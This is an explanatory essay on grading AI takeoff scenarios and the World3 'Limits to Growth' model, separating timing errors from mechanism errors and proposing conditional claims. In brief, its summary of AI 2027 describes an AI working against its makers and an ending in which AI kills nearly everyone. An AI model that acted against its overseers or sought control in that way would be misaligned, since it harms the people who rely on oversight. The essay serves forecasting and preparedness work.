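# Scoring long-range AI takeoff scenarios when timing and mechanism can fail separately

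## What a takeoff scenario claims and how it can be wrong

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability. No complete takeoff has happened yet, so people who want to prepare for one rely on written scenarios of how it might go. A scenario makes two kinds of claim. Its *mechanism* is the chain of causes that the writer expects to produce the outcome, such as AI systems that program well speeding up the research that leads to better AI systems. Its *schedule* is the dates the writer gives for the events in that chain and the intervals between them. Either can be wrong when the other is right, so a reader who checks only whether an event happened in the predicted year will sometimes reject a sound mechanism or accept a false one.

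### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A *forecast* gives the probabilities its author assigns to future events. A *projection* is a model's output for given inputs, and someone can report it correctly while doubting the inputs or the model. A *scenario* describes one possible course of events in detail, usually without giving a probability for the whole.

A forecast can give a date without describing a mechanism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median in a survey one year before was 2060. Anyone can eventually check whether such a date was right, but if it was wrong, they can't tell from the forecast which cause the researchers misjudged.

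Scenarios have the opposite weakness. They include many causes, but are very unlikely to come true in full. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11% (0.8^10). Finding an error in a scenario therefore means little until one knows what kind it is.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), released by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, contains all three forms. It tells the story of a takeoff month by month, and the team published its models alongside it. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a similar scenario in 2021. He worked with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who came from AI safety research and policy; Romeo Dean, who worked on the estimates of computing power and security; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the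 drafts for a general audience. The team gave predictive accuracy as its goal but called the story "one of many possible futures".

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 AI agents are clumsy and expensive. By early 2026 the company's own AI makes its algorithmic progress (better training methods, not more computing power) 50% faster than it would be with humans alone. In January 2027 a newer system triples the pace. Chinese spies steal that system in February, which tightens the race between the two countries. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human programmer, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Getting from there to superintelligence takes nine months. In October, after signs that the AI is working against its makers, a joint company and government committee votes on whether to go on, and the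 story splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030; in the other, the company slows down and humans keep control.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) also made a projection for the months after March 2027. They took the March coder as given, assumed no growth in the computing power used for training, and simulated when the later milestones would arrive.

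| Milestone | Date in the story | Projected median (80% interval) | Algorithmic progress, relative to humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | taken as given | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times |
| AI researcher vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times |
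| Superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times |

Even with the same starting point, the story reaches superintelligence four months before the model's median, and the model's interval runs past the end of the century. Both dates assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, so neither is a forecast. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two models to estimate when one would arrive, with medians of 2027 and 2028 under Lifland's inputs. Lifland's own forecast was 2030. He explained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that he chose a later date partly because the models might be flawed or might leave something out.

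### The most likely year and the median

Why did the authors set the story in 2027 if they expected the events later? The answer lies in the difference between two summaries of a probability distribution. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In a symmetrical distribution the two coincide. Dates for a new technology are rarely symmetrical, since an event cannot come earlier than today but can be delayed for decades. An invented example shows the effect:

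| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 9% | 34% |
| Running total | 8% | 28% | 45% | 57% | 66% | 100% |

The last column covers many years, none with a probability above 7%. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and also think there is a 72% chance that the year will end without the event.

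Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, were in this position. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top experts at nearly every cognitive task, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland's 80% interval for the superhuman coder ran from 2026, four years before his median for that milestone, to beyond 2050, more than twenty years after it. One reason for the long tail, according to the AI Futures Project, is that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years, so a milestone that does not come soon may take much longer.

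In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the scenario kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means a roughly one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. When the AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved only from 2028 to the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

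The most likely year is also a poor guide to the rest of a story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland described what happens when a writer picks the likeliest event at every point. Suppose that something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%. A story made only of likely months is therefore too calm, and the writer has to include some individually improbable events. A grader who marks each of these as a failed forecast misunderstands how such a scenario is written.

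### The feedback loop

The mechanism in AI 2027, as in most takeoff scenarios, is a feedback loop. AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, which speeds up the research and brings better systems sooner. Those systems take over more of the work, so the next round is even shorter.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the length of each round in two steps. They first estimated how long humans alone, with a fixed stock of hardware, would need to get from one milestone to the next. From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, they gave a 15% chance that no further work would be necessary, and otherwise a median of four years. They then applied the speed-up from AI. Four years of research takes about ten months at five times the human pace and about two months at 25 times. The speed-up rises from five to 25 between the two milestones, and the median of their simulation was 0.3 years,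 a little under four months. They acknowledge that the inputs are largely judgment.

AI speeds up only part of research, which limits the loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would make writing code about 100 times faster, but estimated that algorithmic progress would be only five times as fast, because experiments still take time and people have to interpret the results and choose what to try next. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because in the scenario algorithms account for about half of it and computing power for the other half. When algorithmic progress runs ten times as fast, AI as a whole advances about five times as fast.

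Diminishing returns can also slow the loop, because easy discoveries come first and each further improvement takes more research than the one before. Whether the loop accelerates depends on which grows faster, the speed of research or its difficulty. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each new improvement needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, successive improvements take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and the times keep shrinking. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

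AI speeds up AI research in both of these worlds, but only the first has the mechanism that AI 2027 requires. An observer who sees research double in speed after the first improvement cannot tell which world they are in. Lifland told AXRP that his group remains very uncertain about the balance, though its estimates suggest a very fast loop is plausible. The same difficulty arises with World3, a computer model of the world's population, economy and resources from the early 1970s. Researchers have spent fifty years comparing it with observed data, and different causal accounts can fit the same early figures.

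### Four outcomes

A scenario written in 2025 might claim that automated coding will make research at an AI company several times faster, that the faster research will produce an AI that can do a top researcher's job, and that this AI will arrive by the end of 2028. The mechanism and the schedule can each turn out right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Schedule right | Schedule wrong |
|---|---|---|
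| **Mechanism right** | Automated coders arrive in 2027. Research runs four times as fast, and the AI researcher appears in autumn 2028. | The same events happen in the same order and for the same reasons, but the coders arrive in 2030 and the AI researcher in 2033. |
| **Mechanism wrong** | The AI researcher appears in November 2028, but automated coding had hardly sped up research. The company had bought ten times as much computing power, and that was enough. | Automated coders arrive in 2027, but experiments queue for scarce chips and research barely speeds up. By 2035 there is still no AI researcher. |

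The lower left case is the misleading one, because its author named the right year for the wrong reason. A count of correct dates would rank that author equally with the one in the upper left. The only way to tell them apart is to check the steps in between, by asking whether research at the company sped up and, if so, whether it did so before the AI researcher arrived or only afterwards.

Real scenarios fit the four cells less neatly. A mechanism with several steps can be right about the early steps and wrong about a later one. For example, automated coding might speed up research as described, but the feedback loop might fade before superintelligence. A schedule can also be wrong about when the takeoff begins, how fast it proceeds afterwards, or both. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it plausible that the changes they placed within 2027 would happen up to five times faster or slower, taking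 anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Mechanism and schedule are also linked. The same authors wrote that if the superhuman coder came later than March 2027, they would also expect a longer takeoff, because difficulty in reaching the coder suggests that the later steps will be difficult too. Lifland made the same argument on AXRP in terms of inputs, saying that an early coder would be a sign that capabilities take little computing power and algorithmic work, and a late coder would be a sign that they take more. So a missed date is some evidence about the mechanism even when every link has held so far. Revising the mechanism can also change the schedule. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's median for full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years, mainly because the group had improved its model of how AI automates AI research.

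As of December 2026, nobody can assign AI 2027 to a cell, because the causal links that distinguish it from ordinary fast progress are set in 2027. The AI Futures Project estimates that real progress has run at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

### Why the kind of error matters

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best systems for its own research, so the public and most officials see only weaker ones. A government that accepts this mechanism and begins to prepare will want to know how fast research runs inside AI companies. It will also want strong protection against model theft, and tests before any company lets an AI design its successor. If the mechanism is right but the schedule is late, all of this is still worth doing, and there is more time to do it well. Dropping the work in January 2028 because superintelligence had not arrived would be a bad mistake.

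A wrong mechanism calls for different work. If computing power drives progress and automated research adds little, the signs to watch are chips, data centres and electricity, much of which outsiders can count. If diminishing returns stall the loop, capable AI may spread through the economy for many years without a sudden jump, and job losses or criminal misuse may deserve money that would otherwise go to preparing for one. A scenario that gets the date right for the wrong reason is also a problem here, because it leads officials to trust its next prediction when they have little reason to.

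Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AI scenarios much as defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan. Planners choose plausible and serious contingencies without waiting for agreement on their probability, prepare responses, and decide in advance which observable events should make them reassess. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers that include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks unaided, and the automation of more than half of AI research. They think either would force planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. Such triggers work well if a scenario has the right mechanism but happens later than predicted, because they are not tied to dates. They are less useful if the mechanism is wrong. In the stalling loop of 12, 18 and 27 months, for example, AI could do well over half of AI research and superintelligence might still be decades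 away.

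## What fifty years of checking the World3 model against data shows

Finding out whether a mechanism is right can take decades, and World3 is one of the few models that researchers have followed for that long. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it for the Club of Rome, an international think tank, and published the results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. The book concluded that continued growth would probably end in a collapse of population and industry during the twenty-first century, and that early changes in policy, technology and behaviour could prevent this. No global collapse has happened so far, so researchers have had to grade World3 using data from before the event it models, as anyone grading a takeoff scenario in 2026 must also do.

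### How growth turns into collapse

World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single unit, without countries or social classes. Its five sectors are population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more industrial capital allows more investment, which adds to the capital. Other links slow growth, because farmland is finite and industry uses up non-renewable resources.

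A limit alone might only make growth level off. Meadows, Randers and Meadows, three of the book's four authors, give three causes of overshoot: rapid growth, a limit, and a delay in noticing or responding to the limit. For example, if pollution takes decades to affect harvests and health, a society can emit far too much before it has any reason to stop.

Turner (2008) explains how resource scarcity works in World3 in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital as long as more than about half of the original resources remain. Below half, the share climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter is left. The capital diverted to extraction can no longer replace old factories or support farms, schools and hospitals, so industrial output falls, food and services follow, and eventually the death rate rises. Pollution also does little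 harm at first. It shortens life expectancy by about 0.2% at two or three times its 1970 level, and by only 10% at 40 times the 1970 level. Neither mechanism has much effect on the figures while the world is still growing.

### Two routes to the same collapse

The 1972 book contained twelve scenarios. Later comparisons have focused on four. The table describes these four as they appear in the 2004 version of the model.

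| Scenario | Assumptions | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU), also called the standard run | Historical relationships continue | Resources run short and industry collapses |
| Business as usual 2 (BAU2) | As BAU, with twice the resources | Pollution damages farmland and health, and causes a collapse |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | As BAU2, with very rapid technical progress | The cost of the technology causes a moderate decline |
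| Stabilized world (SW) | As CT, with smaller families and a cap on industrial output | Population and welfare level off without a collapse |

The MIT team estimated that doubling the resources, as BAU2 does, extends industrial growth by only about 20 years, after which pollution brings the collapse. If consumption grows by 4% a year, both consumption and the total extracted double about every 18 years, so a stock twice as large lasts about 18 years longer.

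BAU and BAU2 are *rival mechanisms*, different causal accounts that predict similar early data. Their curves for population, food and industry are much the same until extraction costs start to rise in BAU. We can't tell from theory which limit comes first either, and *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), which uses a much simpler model of resources and waste, leaves that question to observation.

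### Measuring the fit

The main comparisons of World3 with data all use the *normalized root mean square deviation*, or NRMSD. For N years with model values m and observed values d, it is:

NRMSD = √( Σ(m − d)² / N ) ÷ ( Σd / N )

The first part is the typical size of the error, and squaring makes large errors count for more. The second part is the average observed value. A perfect fit scores zero. Suppose a quantity was 100, 110 and 120 in three successive years and the model gave 105, 110 and 111. The errors are 5, 0 and −9, and their squares average about 35. The square root of that is 5.9, and dividing by the mean of 110 gives 0.054, or about 5%.

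Turner also used two checks on the final year of data. The first is the percentage difference between the modelled and observed values. The second is the difference between their recent rates of change, calculated as the model's rate minus the observed rate, divided by the observed rate. A result below −100% on the second check means that the modelled and observed values were moving in opposite directions. Turner treated differences of up to 20% in value and 50% in rate of change as within the uncertainty of the data.

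### Which scenario the world resembled

The MIT team had set the model's parameters with data up to 1970, so Turner tested only the years from 1970 to 2000. He compared data on eight variables with three of the 1972 scenarios and left out BAU2. The table shows the percentage by which each scenario was above or below the data in 2000. It omits services and resources, for which the results depended heavily on the choice of data.

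| Variable | BAU | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 |

BAU came closest overall, but its score on population was perfect only because two errors cancelled out. The birth rate was 15% too high and the death rate 40% too high. Turner argued that the overall match supports the model's structure, because its sectors are so closely connected that a serious flaw in one would spread to many variables. The population result is a counterexample, because the rest of the model still received the correct population despite the errors in both rates. Turner acknowledged that full confirmation would require either an actual collapse or good independent evidence for the model's thresholds.

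His updates in 2012 and 2014 again found that BAU matched the data best. The 2014 paper, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, also used the scenario to predict that collapse would begin in about 2015 with a sharp fall in industrial output per person, which did not happen. In a blog post about the paper, also titled *Is global collapse imminent?*, the economist John Quiggin (2014) had described the prediction as "a pretty big call", since 2015 was then less than four months away.

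The next comparison, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), had a different result. This Harvard master's thesis used the 2004 version of the model, ten variables and all four scenarios. Branderhorst published the work in a journal in 2021 as Gaya Herrington, the name under which most people cite it. She kept Turner's measures and counted how often each scenario was closest to the data, giving a point to every scenario in a tie. CT got seven points, BAU2 six, BAU four and SW three. For two variables, no scenario was close enough to count.

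Branderhorst could not separate the two leaders, BAU2 and CT, because the runs diverge mainly after 2020 and most of her data ended between 2016 and 2018. The counts also depend partly on judgment. BAU2 and CT each got a point for industrial output although their rates of change missed by 64% and 62%, beyond the 50% limit. Without that exception, BAU2 would have had five points and CT six. Branderhorst warned against taking the middle of two runs of a nonlinear model, but she still expected a mixture, with the rich experiencing something like CT and the poor something like BAU2.

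The rates of change in her results are more informative than the values. In BAU, food per person and human welfare were already falling, and industrial output per person was either falling or almost flat, depending on the data series. In the real world all three were still rising, but the BAU values were within 13% of the data for all three because the scenario's downturn had only just begun. Food per person was also falling in the other three scenarios.

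### Refitting the model

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues looked for parameter values that would make the 2004 model match about fifty years of data. They chose 35 parameters and started from their BAU2 values. A program varied each parameter between 50% and 150% of its value, kept the set with the lowest total error, and repeated this until the error stopped falling. The total error is a weighted average of the errors in eight variables, with a weight of 1 for population, 0.7 for food, welfare and ecological footprint (the demand people place on nature), and 0.5 for the rest.

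| NRMSD | BAU | BAU2 | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 0.3318 | 0.3474 | 0.2719 |
| Industrial output | 0.8062 | 1.5463 | 0.4740 |
| Pollution | 0.6753 | 0.3873 | 0.3371 |
| Services per person | 0.9289 | 1.0103 | 0.6188 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.4622 | 0.3337 | 0.3425 |
| Population | 0.0213 | 0.0237 | 0.0183 |
| Food per person | 1.0589 | 0.9911 | 1.1079 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.7027 | 0.8729 | 0.7571 |
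| Human welfare | 0.0890 | 0.1121 | 0.1783 |

The total error was 18% lower than for BAU, mostly because industrial output, pollution and services fitted better. Food and resources fitted slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. The team measured the error on the same data it used to fit the model, so the lower total is no evidence that the new version predicts better. Data from after 2022 will provide the first real test of its predictions.

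Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The fraction of people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, although it cannot exceed 1. The delay before pollution takes effect grew from 20 years to more than 110. These values probably compensate for errors elsewhere in the model.

The refitted model still collapses. Most variables peak higher and a few years later than in BAU, though industrial output peaks slightly earlier. Pollution peaks about fifty years later, which leaves resource depletion as the cause of the collapse. Nebel and colleagues dated the collapse to between 2024 and 2030, but warned that the timing was unreliable because resources and pollution are the sectors with the weakest data.

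They also repeated the search from different starting points. The search that started from BAU's original stock of resources ended at a slightly smaller one, while the search that started from twice that stock ended at one 30% larger than BAU's, with a slightly better fit. Fifty years of data were not enough to determine the initial resource stock, which in the model determines whether resource depletion or pollution ends growth.

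### Why the verdicts differ

| Comparison | Data | Model version | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 8 variables, 1970–2000 | 1972 | BAU |
| Branderhorst | 10 variables, mostly to 2016–2018 | 2004 | BAU2 and CT |
| Nebel and colleagues | 8 variables, about 50 years | 2004 | BAU, narrowly ahead of BAU2 |

The version of the model is one reason. The scenarios separate later in the 2004 version than in the 1972 version, so the same data distinguish them less well. Newer data and different data series are another reason. In Turner's 2014 count, which used the 1972 runs, BAU was closest for six variables and CT for three. When Branderhorst repeated her comparison with those runs, BAU was closest for three and CT for four.

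Several of World3's variables have no exact counterpart in real statistics, so each researcher had to choose *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for them. The choice of proxy can change whether the model looks too high or too low. In Branderhorst's comparison, pollution in BAU was 59% too high if the proxy was carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and 20% too low if it was discarded plastic. For services, Turner used electricity consumption and literacy, which differed by about 20% by 2000.

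Turner and Branderhorst both measured resources as the fraction remaining since 1900, which depends on the estimated size of the original stock. Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of fossil fuels remained in 2000, a range wide enough to be compatible with very different futures. Branderhorst gave BAU and BAU2 the same resource curve because both start at 100%. This seems to be a mistake, since BAU2 starts with twice the stock, and extracting the same amount should therefore lower its remaining fraction half as fast. As a result, the resource data could not distinguish between the two scenarios' mechanisms, as they should have.

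For food, industry, pollution, resources and services, Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates, whereas the earlier studies compared levels. The error for food is above 1 because the typical error in yearly growth was larger than the average growth, which was small. It doesn't mean that the model got the food supply wrong by more than 100%.

The ranking of BAU above BAU2 also depends on one variable. BAU2 fits the growth of industrial output very badly, with an error of 1.55 against 0.81 for BAU. If industrial output is left out of the total, BAU2 ranks higher, with or without the weights. A team that trusted its industrial data a little less could have concluded from the same table that the world was heading for a pollution crisis.

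### Objections and replies

In every scenario in *The Limits to Growth*, the world economy is still growing in 2000. The most widespread criticism of the book, that it predicted exhausted resources or global collapse by that year, is false. Turner found the claim in journals, textbooks and even a United Nations report. One source of the confusion is a table in the book that lists how long known reserves of various minerals would last. Critics quoted the short lifetimes and ignored the next column, which assumed larger reserves.

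William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected in 1973 that the modellers had not drawn their relationships from data. Jay Forrester, the MIT professor whose earlier model, World2, was the basis for World3, replied with two colleagues that they had used data to set the numerical values, though they had not estimated the equations statistically. They also objected that Nordhaus had examined equations in isolation, when the model's behaviour comes from their interaction. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a 2026 essay by the blogger eoinaldo, points out that Nordhaus was writing about World2. His charge is exaggerated if applied to World3, but it was largely fair for World2, in which the only real data appear to have been the world population in 1900 and 1970. The point about interaction is true but does little to defend the models, because a model with the correct structure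 and badly chosen numbers can still collapse at the wrong time or for the wrong reason.

Other economists, including Robert Solow of MIT, objected that the model lacked a price mechanism. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for more or switch to something else. Defenders reply that growth still ends, for other reasons, in scenarios that assume perfect substitution or practically unlimited resources. This is a good defence of the claim that growth must end somehow, but a much weaker defence of BAU, in which scarcity causes the collapse. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than BAU assumed. He still expected growth to stop, but now because of pollution.

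Critics of *The Limits to Growth* have occasionally used a poor test themselves. In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive within ten years, and he lost. As Branderhorst notes, many people took his loss as proof against the book, although nobody from the MIT team had made the bet and World3 does not model individual metals. Ehrlich would have won in some other ten-year periods.

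Sam Cole and Robert Curnow of the University of Sussex ran a stronger test by applying the models to the past. According to eoinaldo, a run that started in 1850 instead of 1900 collapsed by 1970. The run may have failed because parameters chosen for the twentieth century don't suit the nineteenth. Donella Meadows, another of the book's authors, accepted that the model could not cover the whole period from the Industrial Revolution to whatever comes next. But if the relationships changed so much between 1850 and 1900 that the model fails, there is less reason to expect them to hold until 2050.

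*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) gives the number of assumptions in models of this type as a reason to doubt any long-term prediction from them. It also reports the usual reply, that most runs end in collapse even under very different assumptions. Turner found the same in 2013 when he repeated runs in which small parameter changes had altered the results. The trajectories changed but still ended in collapse. This shows that the equations reliably produce collapse, but it doesn't show that they describe the world, because runs of the same model are not independent evidence. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the scenarios are designed so that only coordinated control of population, capital and pollution can prevent collapse. If so, the frequency of collapse partly reflects which ways of avoiding it the modellers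 included.

### Scoring a model that disclaims dates

The MIT team wrote in 1972 that its graphs were "indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only", not exact predictions for any particular year. Today, the Club of Rome similarly describes World3 in *The Limits to Growth model* as a way to test assumptions rather than a single prediction.

That is a reasonable use of a model, but the same standard has to apply to its successes and its failures. Turner's best evidence was that BAU gave nearly the right values for 2000. If that match counts in the model's favour, the failure of its 2015 downturn to appear has to count against it. If only general tendencies matter, the match in 2000 is weak evidence, since nearly every model of a growing world would have shown growth up to then.

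Some claims in the book can still be scored. One is that if the growth trends of 1972 continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits within a hundred years, or by 2072. It will be decades before anyone can call that claim wrong, and if policy changes slow growth, its condition will not have been met. A more specific projection, which can already be checked, was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach about 380 parts per million by 2000 if fossil fuel use continued to grow. The measured figure was about 370, according to eoinaldo.

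The scenarios also differ in the order of events. In BAU, resource extraction absorbs a growing share of capital before industrial output falls. In BAU2, pollution rises sharply and harvests suffer first. A grader can check that order even if everything happens twenty years late. A grader can also test individual links, such as the claim that extraction takes 60% of industrial capital when a quarter of the resources remain. None of the NRMSD comparisons includes extraction's share of capital, although BAU's mechanism works through it. Turner came nearest in 2012, when he examined how much energy oil producers get back for each unit of energy they put in. The steady decline of that ratio fits BAU, but the ratio for oil could also decline in a world that is switching successfully to other energy sources.

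### Why a good fit before the turn proves little

A good fit can't favour one mechanism over another if both would have produced it. Suppose someone in 1972 thinks BAU and BAU2 equally likely, and both runs match the next thirty years equally well. In 2002 that person should still think the two equally likely, however small the errors are. The same data might rule out SW, with its much lower population, but it wouldn't show which kind of collapse to prepare for, or whether a collapse is coming at all.

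The NRMSD makes this worse because it averages over the whole period. In a hypothetical example, a quantity grows by 2% a year for fifty years. A model matches it exactly for 47 years, then falls by 5% in each of the last three. By the final year the model is 19% below the real value and falling while the real value rises. Yet its NRMSD over the fifty years is only 0.053, well within the 20% that Turner and Branderhorst allowed. A grader who relied on that number would report a close match for a model that got its most important prediction wrong. Comparing rates of change would expose the error immediately, which is why Branderhorst's results for food and welfare deserve more attention than her count of closest fits.

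Even a correct model of the growth phase may not describe what follows. Nebel and colleagues say their parameters are valid only for the rising part of the curves, because many of the links are social and economic, and people would reorganise them in a collapse. Most of the available data come from the phase in which the scenarios agree, while the disputed claims concern the phase for which the fitted parameters may no longer hold. Fitting the existing data more precisely will not help resolve those claims, but measuring the links directly might, and data from later years will.

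### How refitting can hide a failure

A model with 35 adjustable parameters and eight mostly smooth data series can quite easily be refitted after it misses a turning point. In a commentary on the refit, PelicanWeb noted that industrial decline in the BAU scenario should have begun between 2010 and 2020, and that this period had passed. It argued that after fifty years the calculation could reasonably use some readjustment.

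*A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) readjusted the model again, because the parameters from Nebel and colleagues produced a slump in industrial output by 2025 at the latest, and no such slump had occurred. Warm suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data Nebel and colleagues used. He raised the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, the value at which the model's industrial output best matched world motor vehicle production. This moved the peak to roughly the present.

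By Warm's account, industrial output with the standard stock of resources peaked in 2010 in the 1972 book and in about 2018 in the technical report that followed. The peak moved to about 2020 in the version that Branderhorst used and to 2023 in the refit. Some of these changes came from better data and a better model, which are good reasons to update. But anyone who looks only at the latest version will always find that the peak is near and the fit is good. Measured against the original run, which put the peak 38 years ahead, the peak was about 15 years late by 2025.

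A late peak does not refute the mechanism, since a larger stock of resources would also delay the decline. Checking that explanation requires evidence about the stock that does not come from the timing of the peak. Researchers do something similar when they rerun old climate models with the emissions that actually occurred. Warm looked for such evidence by extrapolating from past fossil fuel production. He estimated about 1.8 trillion tonnes, more than the model needed, but was unsure whether his tonnes and the model's measure the same thing.

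A grader can avoid this problem by keeping each version as published and treating every refit as a new forecast with its own date. On that basis, the peak in the 1972 BAU run did not occur when forecast, while the collapse that Nebel and colleagues dated to between 2024 and 2030 could still happen in the next four years. Warm's version is harder to score because he compared three values for the stock of resources with vehicle production and found that any of them could turn out to be right, depending on how many vehicles the world builds between 2026 and 2028.

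## Writing claims that state their conditions

Much of the dispute over World3 arose because its authors left later researchers to choose the data and decide how large a miss mattered. Anyone who writes a takeoff scenario can settle such questions before publication by using *conditional claims*, which have the form "if A happens, B follows with probability p within time t".

### From a story to a list of claims

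A writer can turn a narrative into conditional claims in six steps:

1. List the causal links, meaning the places where one event in the story brings about another.
2. For each link, give the condition, the effect, the minimum size of the effect, the longest time it may take, and the probability that it follows.
3. Give the probability that the condition will occur, with a deadline.
4. State the inputs, such as the growth in computing power that the claim takes for granted.
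5. Name the measurement that will settle the claim and the person or organisation that will judge it.
6. List the events that would void the claim, so that it counts neither for nor against the writer.

The size of the effect is easy to leave out. "Automated coding will speed up AI research" is true whether research runs 10% faster or ten times as fast, and only the larger speedup could drive a takeoff.

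Even writers who try hard to make checkable claims can have trouble choosing a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote that their biggest error in AI 2027 so far was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey they used showed no change, although AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A different measure may have been better, but writers who replace measures only after bad results will look more accurate than they are.

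The measurement also has to be precise enough for the claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to settle a claim that the rate of progress will at least double.

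A hostile reader can help with the last two steps. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2016) proposes that opposing schools of thought negotiate reputational bets on the issues that divide them, and keep scorecards that give both sides a reason to honour the result. A hostile reader who has to agree to the list of events that would void the claim will object to any that look too convenient.

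### One passage of AI 2027, before and after

In the story's version of 2027, as Lifland summarised it on AXRP, AI's progress in coding prompts China to steal the leading company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). The theft tightens the race, and automated coding lets AI improve itself until it reaches superintelligence.

The passage contains at least four causal links, but nobody could score them as written. It leaves out how much faster research has to run, how late the next milestone can be, and what a grader should conclude if China steals nothing because the company has given its model away. The table rewrites part of the passage as three claims that the authors could have published in April 2025.

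| | Speed-up | AI researcher | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A company has a superhuman coder | A company has a superhuman coder | AI makes a US company's algorithmic progress three times as fast |
| Probability of the condition by the end of 2030 | 50% | 50% | 65% (invented) |
| Effect and size | Its algorithmic progress runs at least three times as fast as with humans alone | The same company has a superhuman AI researcher | The Chinese government obtains the weights of its best model |
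| Longest lag | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Probability of the effect, given the condition | 80% (invented) | 90% | 50% (invented) |
| Inputs | Computing power for experiments does not shrink | Computing power for training stays constant | Security stops criminal groups but not states |
| Measurement and judge | METR's estimate, from company data, of the speed-up due to AI | Three outside researchers, using the published definition | A public finding by the US government |
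| Void if | A law keeps the coder out of AI research | A law or agreement halts training for over three months | The company publishes the weights |

The 50% figure comes from Lifland's median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. The 90% figure comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the AI researcher, which ended in March 2028, 12 months after the date they assumed for the coder. An 80% interval leaves 10% above its upper end, so under their model the researcher had a 90% chance of arriving within those 12 months.

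Splitting the passage into separate claims shows which ones depend on each other. For example, the claims about research speed are unaffected if the theft never happens. The row of inputs helps a grader catch a forecast that was right for the wrong reason. If the AI researcher arrives on time but the company has bought far more computing power than the claim assumed, the grader will check the speed-up claim for evidence of whether automated coding was responsible.

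The definitions still need care. According to Lifland and colleagues, a company has a superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where it would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. In their comparison, the company without AI can have the best human researchers in the world. A real company can use both humans and AI, so it will never face that choice, and a judge has to infer which it would prefer.

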